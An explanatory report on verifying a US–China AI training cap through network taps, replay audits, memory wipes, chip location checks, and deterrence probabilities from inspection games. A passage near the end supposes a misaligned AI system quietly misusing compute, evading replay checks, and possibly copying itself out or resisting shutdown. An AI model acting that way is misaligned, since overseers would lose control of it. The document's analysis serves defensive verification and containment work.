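### One request, from tap to verdict

Suppose China is checking an American data centre, and a customer asks a chatbot running there to summarise a contract. The request travels over a network cable to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips. Guards and sensors have to ensure that this cable is the pod's only connection to the outside.

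A splitter copies the signal to a network tap supplied by China. The tap can't separate the contract's traffic from the rest, which includes staff logins, file transfers and other customers' requests. It divides the stream into groups of packets and computes a hash for each group. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit in the group changes. Nobody can practically reconstruct the traffic from the hash.

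These hashes are commitments that fix the record now, so that China can check it later without having seen it beforehand. During this stage, China receives only the hashes. The American operator gets a copy of every hash and recomputes it from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. The operator keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, which might list a run of hashes as the answer to a particular request.

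Some weeks later, China picks a random sample of hashes that includes the one for the contract summary. The challenge goes through a data diode into an audit room inside the American data centre. The operator must supply the room with the original traffic and the settings needed to rerun the job. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check.

The audit room has at least three small clusters, each cut off from outside networks. The United States trusts one, China another, and a third party yet another. Each cluster receives the same data and replays the request by running the declared model on the same contract and checking whether it gives the recorded answer.

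A cluster fast enough for this needs AI chips, which its owner may not trust either. Cankaya therefore divides the work between a small, simple device that the owner trusts and a fast machine that nobody has to trust. The small device sends the fast machine the contract but not the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself, so a sabotaged machine can't fake a match.

The clusters then check whether the job followed the treaty's rules, for example by testing whether it was inference or training and whether the model was on an approved list. If all the verdicts agree, both governments receive a minimal result, perhaps only the hashes that China challenged. If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the room, and investigators have to find out whether cheating or a fault caused the disagreement.

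Replaying contract summaries supports the training cap by accounting for the pod's output. If permitted inference explains nearly everything on the cable, there is little capacity left to send out a secretly trained model, and a secret model that answered customers from inside the pod would fail the replay. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* provides a way to measure the capacity left for smuggling out other results, which shrinks as a permitted computation better predicts each output.

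To cheat, a state would have to make the tap produce false hashes that pass later challenges, because China would notice if the tap were disabled and the hashes stopped. Cankaya concedes that the state could secretly practise this on a replica. He also assumes that guards, cameras and random inspections will be necessary for the foreseeable future, so his design needs tamper evidence too, mostly for cables, taps and doors.

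Declared training is harder to cover than inference. A large training run spreads across the whole cluster, so either the monitored perimeter has to enclose the whole cluster or the taps have to go on internal links, which are much faster. Amodo's engineers are investigating whether passive splitters work at those speeds.

A cheating operator could also try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, leaking a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years.

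### The verifier as a spy

The same leak would be far more serious if the verifier used it to steal secrets. At one kilobit per second, a thousand-word description of a new training method takes less than a minute to send. In the audit room, Chinese hardware handles American model weights and customers' data in readable form. Cankaya accepts that a leak of even a few bits there could matter.

The prover's main protection is that it sees everything the verifier's devices send. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* adds that the taps can be simple enough for the prover to inspect physically, because the complicated analysis happens elsewhere. A copy of the data would not reveal a message hidden in its timing or in the exact shape of the light pulses. The prover therefore passes the data through a gateway that converts the light into an electrical signal and back,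 and sends the data on at randomised times. The verifier gets a copy of the gateway's output to confirm that the prover hasn't altered the result.

The one remaining leak is that China's cluster could give a wrong verdict on purpose, and the resulting disagreement would convey one bit of information. Cankaya suggests agreeing on a limit for such disagreements, after which the prover may treat them as suspicious. The audit room could be as small as three racks, so it would be practical to guard it far more strictly than the rest of the data centre.

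Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the verifier's hardware on site. These mathematical proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the operator would produce one for each request that China challenged. Producing them is slow. zkLLM, a system Cankaya cites, needed 803 seconds on an Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Standard versions hide the weights but disclose the model's architecture, which a company may also want to keep secret.

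A FlexHEG guard processor monitors everything the AI chip does, but it stays in the owner's building and sends nothing without the owner's permission. In the simplest version, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor gives the owner a signed certificate, and the owner decides whether to show it to anyone. The greater danger is that whoever can change the guard's software can restrict what the chips do. Petrie and colleagues would require an agreed number of parties to sign each update, and would let owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules.

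Inspections bring foreign nationals close to the machines. The host can limit inspectors to examining seals, serial numbers and racks that are switched off. Cankaya suggests that the host insist on teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch each other. Sending a chip to a laboratory is a larger concession, because the inspectors' government can then study its design.

### The cost of an exact replay

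Replay works best if the second run gives exactly the same result as the first. If the auditors accept answers that are only close, a state can hide information in the differences, and the three clusters may give conflicting results even when nobody has cheated.

Exact agreement is difficult because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling at once.

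Engineers can fix the order in advance, but this slows the computation. The American company Thinking Machines reports losing about 5 per cent of speed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek calls its own loss minimal. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, avoids this loss for inference. He found that widely used inference software already gives identical results under identical conditions, as long as it avoids operations whose outcome depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The operator only has to record the conditions: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes while the system is running, so the operator records just one extra whole number per step.

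Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the arithmetic of several Nvidia chips, so auditors can replay a job without owning the same hardware. The rounding errors are then useful evidence, because a job run on chips or software other than those declared can leave different errors.

This moves most of the burden from the operator to the audit room. Nobody has optimised the emulator for speed, and Cankaya demonstrated it on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. How slow the replay can be depends mainly on how many requests the parties want to check.

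### Wiping the memory

A pod might pass every sampled replay and still be carrying out a forbidden training run a little at a time, storing its progress in memory. Periodically wiping the memory would destroy that progress, but the verifier needs proof that the wipe was complete.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a test of a method in which the prover fills the memory with random-looking numbers and the verifier asks for the contents of random locations, allowing about a millisecond for each reply. If the prover has kept something else in one of those locations, it won't have the right number. Sending 500 terabytes of numbers to a rack would take two to three hours, so the rack generates them from a short seed. Each number depends on many earlier ones, so the prover can't recalculate a missing one in time.

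This safeguard requires a lot of computation. The most direct way to fill 130 gibibytes requires a processor to calculate about 2,000 numbers for every one it keeps, which would take around 61 hours. Dividing the memory into sections and filling them in parallel is much faster, and Amodo's engineers estimate 43 minutes for a tray of Nvidia's GB200 system. Disks are the main obstacle. The one-terabyte drive the engineers tested slowed to an average of 160 mebibytes per second and took about 95 minutes to fill, which implies more than 24 hours for the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system. They extrapolated both GB200 figures from tests on other hardware and have not published a time for the questioning stage.

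A daily wipe would take up 3 per cent of a pod's working time if each wipe took 43 minutes, but even a weekly wipe would take up a seventh if each took 24 hours. Operators might avoid this by keeping the disks outside the monitored machines, which Amodo lists as a question for further work. The engineers expect to leave up to a gibibyte unwiped, about a thousandth of the space that a trillion-parameter model needs at one byte per parameter.

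### Testing against an attacker

Parts of Cankaya's system are ordinary technology. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic in Frankfurt. Making such equipment safe for two hostile states is untested. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap that double-checks the hashes on separate processors, so the two sides need not trust the same one. Cankaya's overview says that engineers still have to validate this design and try to break it. Nobody has yet built a hardwired version of the filter that removes hidden signals from the traffic. The overview also leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to protect the alarm that reports a disagreement.

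Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month programme in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. One target is to estimate computation from power readings to within 10 per cent. That would help find gross misreporting, but on a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents a 10 per cent error could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough to reach the example cap in about 290 days. Power readings alone therefore can't verify the cap on a cluster of that size.

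| Design | What the prover must trust | What the verifier must trust | Lead time | Retrofit or new chips | Remaining weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | The guard processor and the parties who sign its updates | The guard processor, the enclosure and their supply chains | Target of 2–4 years to manufacture; 6–8 years or more to wide use, on Ansari's estimate | New chips for the full design | Nobody knows publicly what it would cost a state to open an enclosure |
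| Tamper evidence with inspection | The inspectors' conduct inside the data centre | The seals, the chip register and continued access | Inspections could begin now; sealed AI chips need development | Retrofit may be possible | Seals do not show what a chip computed, and inspectors may find the evidence too late |
| Cankaya's external checks | Its own devices, the splitters and diodes, and the isolation of the audit room | Its own devices, the splitters and diodes, and the guarding of cables and taps | Goal of weeks or months to deploy, once engineers have built and tested the missing parts | Retrofit | Data that bypasses the taps, and training traffic on links that are hard to tap |

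## Is a well-resourced state the right benchmark?

Sealing every new AI chip in a FlexHEG enclosure would take years, partly because its designers want the enclosure to withstand attack in a government laboratory. A software check that only has to stop smugglers could start much sooner. Researchers disagree about which opponent to design for, and the choice affects how soon an agreement could begin and how much each side could rely on it.

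### Why some designs assume a state

Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a well-resourced state because they expect governments to play a large part in the most advanced AI projects. Companies now do large training runs in a few big data centres, but Scher and Thiergart think a cheater under a treaty ban would try to hide the work and might spread it over several smaller sites. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about 580 days to reach the example cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but four such sites would need only about 145 days if the links between them didn't slow training. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

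The FlexHEG designers and Cankaya also plan for states, which under a treaty would control the sites. Cankaya plans for the hardest case so that the design will cover easier ones. But neither design depends on perfect protection from the start. Cankaya assumes that a cheating state wants to stay hidden, which makes the state cheaper to defend against. The FlexHEG designers, whom Ansari quotes, accept that early versions "may need to compromise on security" and that strong physical protection could take several years.

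### Matching the attacker to the use

Other researchers would start from what a check is for. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that the defences a chip needs depend on where and why people use it. CNAS recommends introducing simple mechanisms now, such as confirming which country a chip is in, while funding research on stronger ones for higher stakes. Ansari asks only that interference leave traces when the opponent is a state, but wants the hardware to make cheating more expensive than complying when the opponent is a company or non-state group.

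*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates checks on where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for. These checks guard against different opponents. A smuggler lies about where the chips are, and a shell company lies about who is behind it. The training cap mainly concerns what chips are used for, which the state hosting them might lie about.

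The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Scher and Thiergart themselves list domestic regulation and less capable adversaries as priorities for future work.

### Rough warnings first

Verifiers can also start with cheap, imprecise signals and improve them later. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) applied this reasoning to chip location. Lohn argued that AI chips are so valuable that some burden on their makers is probably worthwhile, even if smugglers can find ways around the checks.

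The same approach could work for chip use. Cloud providers already record power draw, network traffic and chip activity for billing and maintenance. Ansari reports that software trained on such records identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. A result of "possibly training" would not need to be proof, because it would only tell inspectors where to look. But that figure comes from operators who were not trying to deceive anyone, and no one has systematically measured how far accuracy falls when operators are. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to tell training from inference by power use if a state were disguising the work.

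A rough check can still be a strong one. Scher and Thiergart also describe limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about what the chips were computing, but a state would struggle to evade the limit as long as inspectors could watch the cables. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology.

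### Location checks against a smuggler

Chip location is a good test of the benchmark because the same check can be used against a smuggler or a state. The most promising version uses timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay the reply from a nearby chip.

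IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares timing-based location checks with satellite positioning (GPS). GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but someone can fake it with about $200 of equipment. IAPS considers methods like GPS adequate only for owners who are very worried about being caught, such as a closely supervised international company. Timing is much harder to fake, but it is accurate only to between 10 and 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method.

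Officials enforcing export controls mostly need to know that a chip is not in a banned country. IAPS considers this easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere, and estimates that a software solution would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would only need to update the chips' firmware.

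Smugglers often work through a company in a third country such as Malaysia. The company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then sent them on to China. A single inspection could not reveal this plan. Soon after the chips left, daily location checks would have shown that they had stopped responding or were responding too slowly.

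The check would not have brought the chips back. Unless a chip stops working when it fails a check, a smuggler can let it stop responding. The company that bought the chips may be gone by the time anyone investigates. CNAS notes that setting up a shell company takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing one can take years. The check does give officials an early warning, which they can use to stop the next shipment and question the reseller. That is a substantial gain for a policy that aims to make smuggling slower and more expensive.

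### The same check against a state

A state that backs the smuggler may be able to extract the secret key. It would have little reason to do this for a single shipment, since chips that don't reply still compute as well as any others. But if the United States cut off a supplier because its chips didn't reply, the state might think the laboratory work worthwhile, since faking the replies would keep the supply open. IAPS expects that combining timing with a central register of chips would make it impractical for most non-state attackers to fake locations on a large scale.

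In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel try to do without the key by identifying each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells) from its hardware fingerprint, the small physical differences between one chip and the next. Their prototype recognised up to 100 per cent of chips in small-scale tests. Recognising a few chips that nobody has tampered with is much easier than recognising millions whose owner may be trying to make them pass for other chips.

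Under the training cap, even a location check that nobody could fake would leave most of the problem unsolved. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A state could therefore move declared chips to a hidden building ten miles away without changing the result. Even if the chips stayed where they were, inspectors would not know whether the state was using them to serve customers or to train a forbidden model.

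Control of the servers matters too. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems. Nvidia firmly denies this. For a treaty, each government would probably want to run its own timing servers and examine the software on the chips.

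### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as an optional program for data-centre operators. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there.

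Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 per cent of the estimated world total of frontier AI chips. It runs on three generations of Nvidia chips but provides signed attestations only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 belongs to the oldest generation, so it does not get them. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement for foreign neoclouds starts or what happens to companies that refuse.

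The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would legally require such checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Accounts of that version differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it did not force companies to add location tracking and accepted some of their existing security practices. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarises a House committee press release that lists location verification among the main provisions.

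By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval it needed to enter the final defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the current text directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

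Both measures are aimed at smugglers. A chip that stops reporting will keep working, and the owner of an older chip can send Nvidia an unsigned report. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, dismissed chip tracking as "regulatory theater" that would burden honest companies while smuggling networks evaded it. Hoefer argues that smugglers can route location signals through other computers. This works against some kinds of tracking but is weak against methods that time the chip's reply, because a detour slows the reply and makes the chip seem further away. Hoefer's point that a chip's location reveals little about who benefits from it is much stronger, and it applies to both smugglers and states.

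### Too high or too low

Setting a high benchmark can delay verification by years. Ansari's timeline gives leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop a way of counting operations on the chip itself, then another four years for the new chips to spread. Ansari takes these figures from an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues, so the two reports don't provide independent estimates. If work began now, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari cites a finding that the computation behind the largest models has doubled about every six months. If this continued, which is far from certain, the largest runs would use about 2,000 times as much computation by mid-2032. By then, more countries might also be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the same mechanism.

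Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of FlexHEG. In November 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, but nobody had fabricated it by April 2026.

These delays apply to mechanisms inside or around the chip. Governments don't have to wait for those mechanisms to adopt a treaty designed for a state adversary because, as Scher and Thiergart stress, physical access can often replace advanced technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

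Setting the benchmark too low is also risky. Ansari warns that weak mechanisms can give a false sense of security and delay the development of better ones. Negotiators in a hurry would be tempted to reuse a program that already runs on 100,000 GPUs, even though its makers designed it to stop smugglers. If researchers then showed that a laboratory could extract the keys, the two governments would have to redesign their checks while the treaty was in force, each wondering whether the other had already known about the flaw. CNAS also warns that rushing such mechanisms into use without research and testing could force a choice between security and usability.

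The two mistakes differ in how easily governments can undo them. If timing software fails, governments have lost perhaps $1 million and can replace it with an update, but a flaw in the silicon may force them to replace the chips, at a cost of more than $100 billion. It makes sense to introduce software checks early, provided that officials say clearly which attackers the checks can stop, and to apply the state benchmark only to parts that are expensive to change and to any check on which a treaty depends.

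### Attackers the benchmark leaves out

A state outside the agreement has promised nothing and does not have to admit inspectors. If it has few advanced chips, the parties can limit the danger by controlling what they sell to it. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls help verification by keeping AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

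Such a state could also rent chips to a party that wants to cheat. A company can use computing power abroad without importing any components, as TecnoAndroid notes, and the chips would pass every location check. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop companies from evading its export controls in this way, requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, Martin reports. A training cap would need something similar, since inspections in American and Chinese data centres would not reveal a training run in Brazil.

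A company that cheats without its government's knowledge has fewer resources than a state, so equipment that stops a state should usually stop the company too. But the treaty may deter the company less. If the main penalty is that the rival country drops the cap and races ahead, the harm is spread across the whole nation, and the managers of a company close to bankruptcy might accept that risk. Domestic law has to deter them with fines or prison. Each cloud provider sees only its own customers, but the government, unlike foreign inspectors, can require all providers to verify customers' identities and then combine their records. Ansari considers identity checks straightforward within one provider but difficult to coordinate among several.

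The benchmark fits worst when the adversary is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Such a system might run in a data centre whose owner obeys the treaty. The operator would report every job honestly, the hashes would match, and each replay would give the recorded answer, even if the system was using some of those jobs for its own purposes. The checks would confirm that an approved model produced the output, but they would not detect that the model was misaligned.

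The threat of exposure might not restrain a misaligned AI system. A government caught cheating has something to lose, because it still has to run a country and deal with a rival. An AI system that expects its developers to replace it within months may have little to lose, although one with long-term aims might hide as carefully as any state. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to help anyone violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but possibly as hard for future systems as the general problem of making AI pursue the right aims. Such training could stop a government from using an obedient model to cheat, but it offers little protection against a misaligned model, because a model that has not adopted its developers' aims may not have adopted this rule either.

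### Four uses and their standards

How much failure is acceptable depends on what the verification is for. Suppose smugglers try to send 50,000 H100-equivalents to China and location checks lead officials to stop 80 per cent of them. For an export control this is a success, because China gets 40,000 fewer chips. But if a state that had signed the training cap hid the other 10,000, it could reach the cap in about 290 days. With 1,000 chips it would need about eight years, so the table uses 1,000 as the most a treaty could leave unaccounted for. Better algorithms would make even 1,000 chips more dangerous over time, so the parties would have to lower the limit.

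| Use | Main adversary | Acceptable failure | Standard of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Smugglers and shell companies, sometimes with a state's help | Some chips get through (10,000 of 50,000 in the example), but officials learn which buyers diverted them | Timed location checks, a chip register and site visits that make smuggling slower and more expensive |
| A national limit on training runs | A company acting without its government's knowledge | The regulator discovers a run late, but can still punish the company and keep the model out of use | Signed firmware, identity checks, and records that the government combines across cloud providers |
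| The US–China training cap | The government that hosts the chips | Up to 1,000 H100-equivalents remain unaccounted for | Tamper-evident equipment and random inspections, with no reliance on keys that a state could extract |
| Containing a misaligned AI system | The system itself, possibly with no fear of exposure | The system misuses some computing time, but cannot copy itself out of the data centre | Physical limits on outgoing data and a shutdown that the system cannot block |

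## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

Random inspections will sometimes miss a violation. If the United States and China use them to enforce the training cap, each needs to know how likely detection must be to deter the other from cheating, and how many inspections that requires. Cryptographers studied a version of this problem in the 2000s.

### A cheater who fears exposure

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies how people who distrust one another can compute something together from private information. In a sealed-bid auction without an auctioneer, for example, the bidders want to learn who won without revealing their bids to each other. A protocol specifies which messages each bidder's computer should send, and its designer has to decide what misbehavior by bidders to guard against.

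Protocol designers had mostly assumed one of two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives. Protocols built on this assumption are fast but offer little protection against anyone who deviates from the protocol. A malicious adversary may do anything. Protocols that withstand one give much stronger guarantees, but very few were efficient enough to use.

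Aumann and Lindell defined a covert adversary, which falls between the semi-honest adversary and the malicious one. It may break the rules in any way but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, for which exposure would be too embarrassing. Their protocols guarantee that the honest parties will catch an attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor and written ε. If ε is 1/2, a cheater has at most an even chance of escaping detection, and one who does escape may learn everyone's secrets.

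The guarantee has to be relative to how often someone cheats, because a party that cheats in one run out of 100 can't be caught in more than one run out of 100, however good the protocol is. Aumann and Lindell therefore guarantee that a party who successfully cheats with probability q will be caught with probability at least ε × q. They also rejected the assumption that a covert adversary never takes a noticeable risk of being caught, because the guarantee would then not cover anyone willing to accept a one-in-a-million chance of exposure.

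One of their protocols shows where the savings come from. The first party prepares several scrambled copies of the computation. The second picks one copy to use and makes the first party open all the others for inspection. Someone who tampers with a single copy escapes only if the second party happens to pick that one. With ℓ copies, and with each input bit split into m random pieces as a further safeguard, the deterrence factor is:

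ε = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2^(1−m))

Setting both numbers to 3 gives an ε of 1/2, and setting both to 10 gives about 9/10. A comparable protocol that withstood malicious adversaries required work proportional to a security parameter of at least 680, which researchers hoped to reduce to 160. Accepting a one-in-ten chance of missing a cheat therefore meant far less computation.

Aumann and Lindell also require detection accuracy, meaning that the protocol almost never accuses an honest party. They consider this crucial because a cheater could otherwise blame an anomaly in the protocol. All the honest parties must also agree on who cheated, or they can't punish anyone. Crashes are a problem because the basic definition can count stopping halfway as cheating. Aumann and Lindell suggest that an honest party can save its work to disk and resume after a crash. They also offer a stricter definition under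 which stopping never counts as cheating, although it may need a less efficient protocol.

### From auctions to states

Cankaya applies the covert-adversary model to rival governments. Someone who attacks openly can keep trying until an attempt works, so the defender has to stop every attempt. A state that wants to stay hidden fails as soon as one attempt is detected, so the verifier can combine several imperfect methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk. If three independent methods each catch 40 per cent of attempts, together they catch about 78 per cent, because the chance of escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent.

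But the methods may not be independent. If the same trick defeats all three, the combined chance of detection could be as low as 40 per cent. A state can rehearse on a replica and wait to cheat until it has found such a trick. Even so, Cankaya argues that getting past every layer at once, on every attempt, is harder than finding one weak point.

Two parts of the original guarantee do not carry over to data centres. Aumann and Lindell can prove their value of ε from the protocol, and it holds even against a cheater who doesn't mind being exposed. In a data centre, ε depends on guards, seals and hardware, so the verifier has to estimate it. The verifier also can't guarantee that an honest state will never set off an alarm, because a hardware fault can also cause a hash mismatch.

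The cryptographic definition also doesn't specify how high ε should be. That depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose, which the definition doesn't include.

### When cheating stops paying

Let G be the value to a state of cheating without detection, L its loss if the verifier catches it, and p the probability that this happens. If complying is worth zero, then cheating is worth on average:

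(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is zero or less when p × L is at least (1 − p) × G, and rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

The detection probability needed depends only on the ratio of gain (G) to loss (L), so the choice of unit doesn't matter. If G and L are both 10, the verifier needs a detection probability of at least 50 per cent. If L rises to 90, 10 per cent is enough. A verifier with weak instruments can therefore compensate with heavy penalties, as long as the state believes the penalties will follow.

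Game theorists have studied arms inspections in this way since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives the same threshold for a state that has signed a disarmament treaty, but states it in terms of the probability of escaping detection. He also applies the method to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger gains nothing by travelling without a ticket once the share of passengers checked reaches the fare divided by the fine. With a hypothetical fare of €4 and fine of €60, checking one passenger in 15 would be enough.

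A state responds to the detection probability it expects, which may differ from the real one. Avenhaus shows how deterrence can fail when checks are a burden to the inspectors. If the state is complying, the inspectors would rather check less, and the state can foresee that they will. In his model, the inspectors solve this by credibly announcing their strategy in advance. For the training cap, the two governments could write the sampling rate into the treaty and automate the random selection of jobs, so that everyone knows how many jobs the verifier will check but not which ones.

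### When the state keeps what it gained

The condition above assumes that a state loses its gain when the verifier catches it. But a state can still have a secretly trained model after it is caught, and it can copy that model. Aumann and Lindell address the same problem in the strictest of their three definitions, under which a cheater who gets caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker definitions to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

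If the state keeps the whole gain, cheating is worth G − p × L, and the condition becomes:

p ≥ G / L

Cankaya uses a rule of this form, in which the likelihood of detection times the penalty for getting caught must exceed the expected gain. The two conditions differ little when the penalty is much larger than the gain. With a gain (G) of 10 and a penalty (L) of 90, the threshold rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. With both at 10, it rises from 50 to 100 per cent, so any chance of escape makes cheating worthwhile.

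A breakout could be worth far more than 10. The last two rows below use a gain of 1,000 as an example of a decisive strategic lead.

| Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Detection needed if the state loses the gain | Detection needed if the state keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 92% | No probability is high enough |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | No probability is high enough |

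The last row matters because a decisive lead can also reduce the loss. A government that has just pulled far ahead of its rival may have little to fear from sanctions or a renewed race.

In practice a state would probably keep part of its gain after being caught. If it keeps a fraction k, the probability of detection needed to deter it is G / (L + (1 − k) × G), which is only achievable if L is at least k × G. With a gain G of 1,000 and a loss L of 90, the verifier's side must be able to take away at least 91 per cent of the gain, or even certain detection will not deter cheating. For a gain this large, better sensors are less useful than a way to undo the advantage, for example by forcing the state to delete the model or by having the resources to catch up quickly.

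Arms controllers have long used similar reasoning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if the country could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A response that offsets the threat early enough lowers G.

A detection probability high enough to deter cheating may still leave cheating likely to succeed. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a 32 per cent chance of detection is just enough to deter a secret advance, but a state that tries one anyway succeeds about 68 per cent of the time. The verifier also has to guess its rival's G and L, and if its guess for G is too low, it would have about this chance of catching a state that was never deterred. Negotiators would do better to set p using the highest plausible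 value of G.

### How many random checks?

Suppose that a data centre's records list many separate jobs and that a share f of them break the treaty. A check on one randomly chosen job misses the violations with probability 1 − f. The chance that n independent checks all miss is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the jobs are violations, 300 checks all miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and so find at least one with a probability of 95 per cent. If the share is 0.1 per cent, 300 checks succeed only 26 per cent of the time, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. In general, a verifier who wants 95 per cent needs roughly 3/f checks. Cankaya gives these figures:

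| Checks | Chance of finding a 1% share | Chance of finding a 0.1% share | Largest share consistent with a clean result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.03% |

The total number of jobs does not appear in the formula. As long as the sample is a small part of the total, 300 checks are as informative about a billion jobs as about a million. A state can't reduce its risk of detection by building more data centres unless the share of jobs that break the rules also shrinks.

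The formula also gives the number of checks needed to reach each deterrence threshold. If violations make up 1 per cent of the jobs, 11 checks give a 10 per cent chance of detection, 69 give 50 per cent, and 249 give the 92 per cent needed for deterrence when the gain is 1,000 and the loss 90. Raising p from 10 to 92 per cent takes about 240 more checks, very few for a cluster that handles millions of jobs a day. For work that appears in the records, even a high threshold is practical if each check takes reasonably few resources.

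### A budget for zero-knowledge proofs

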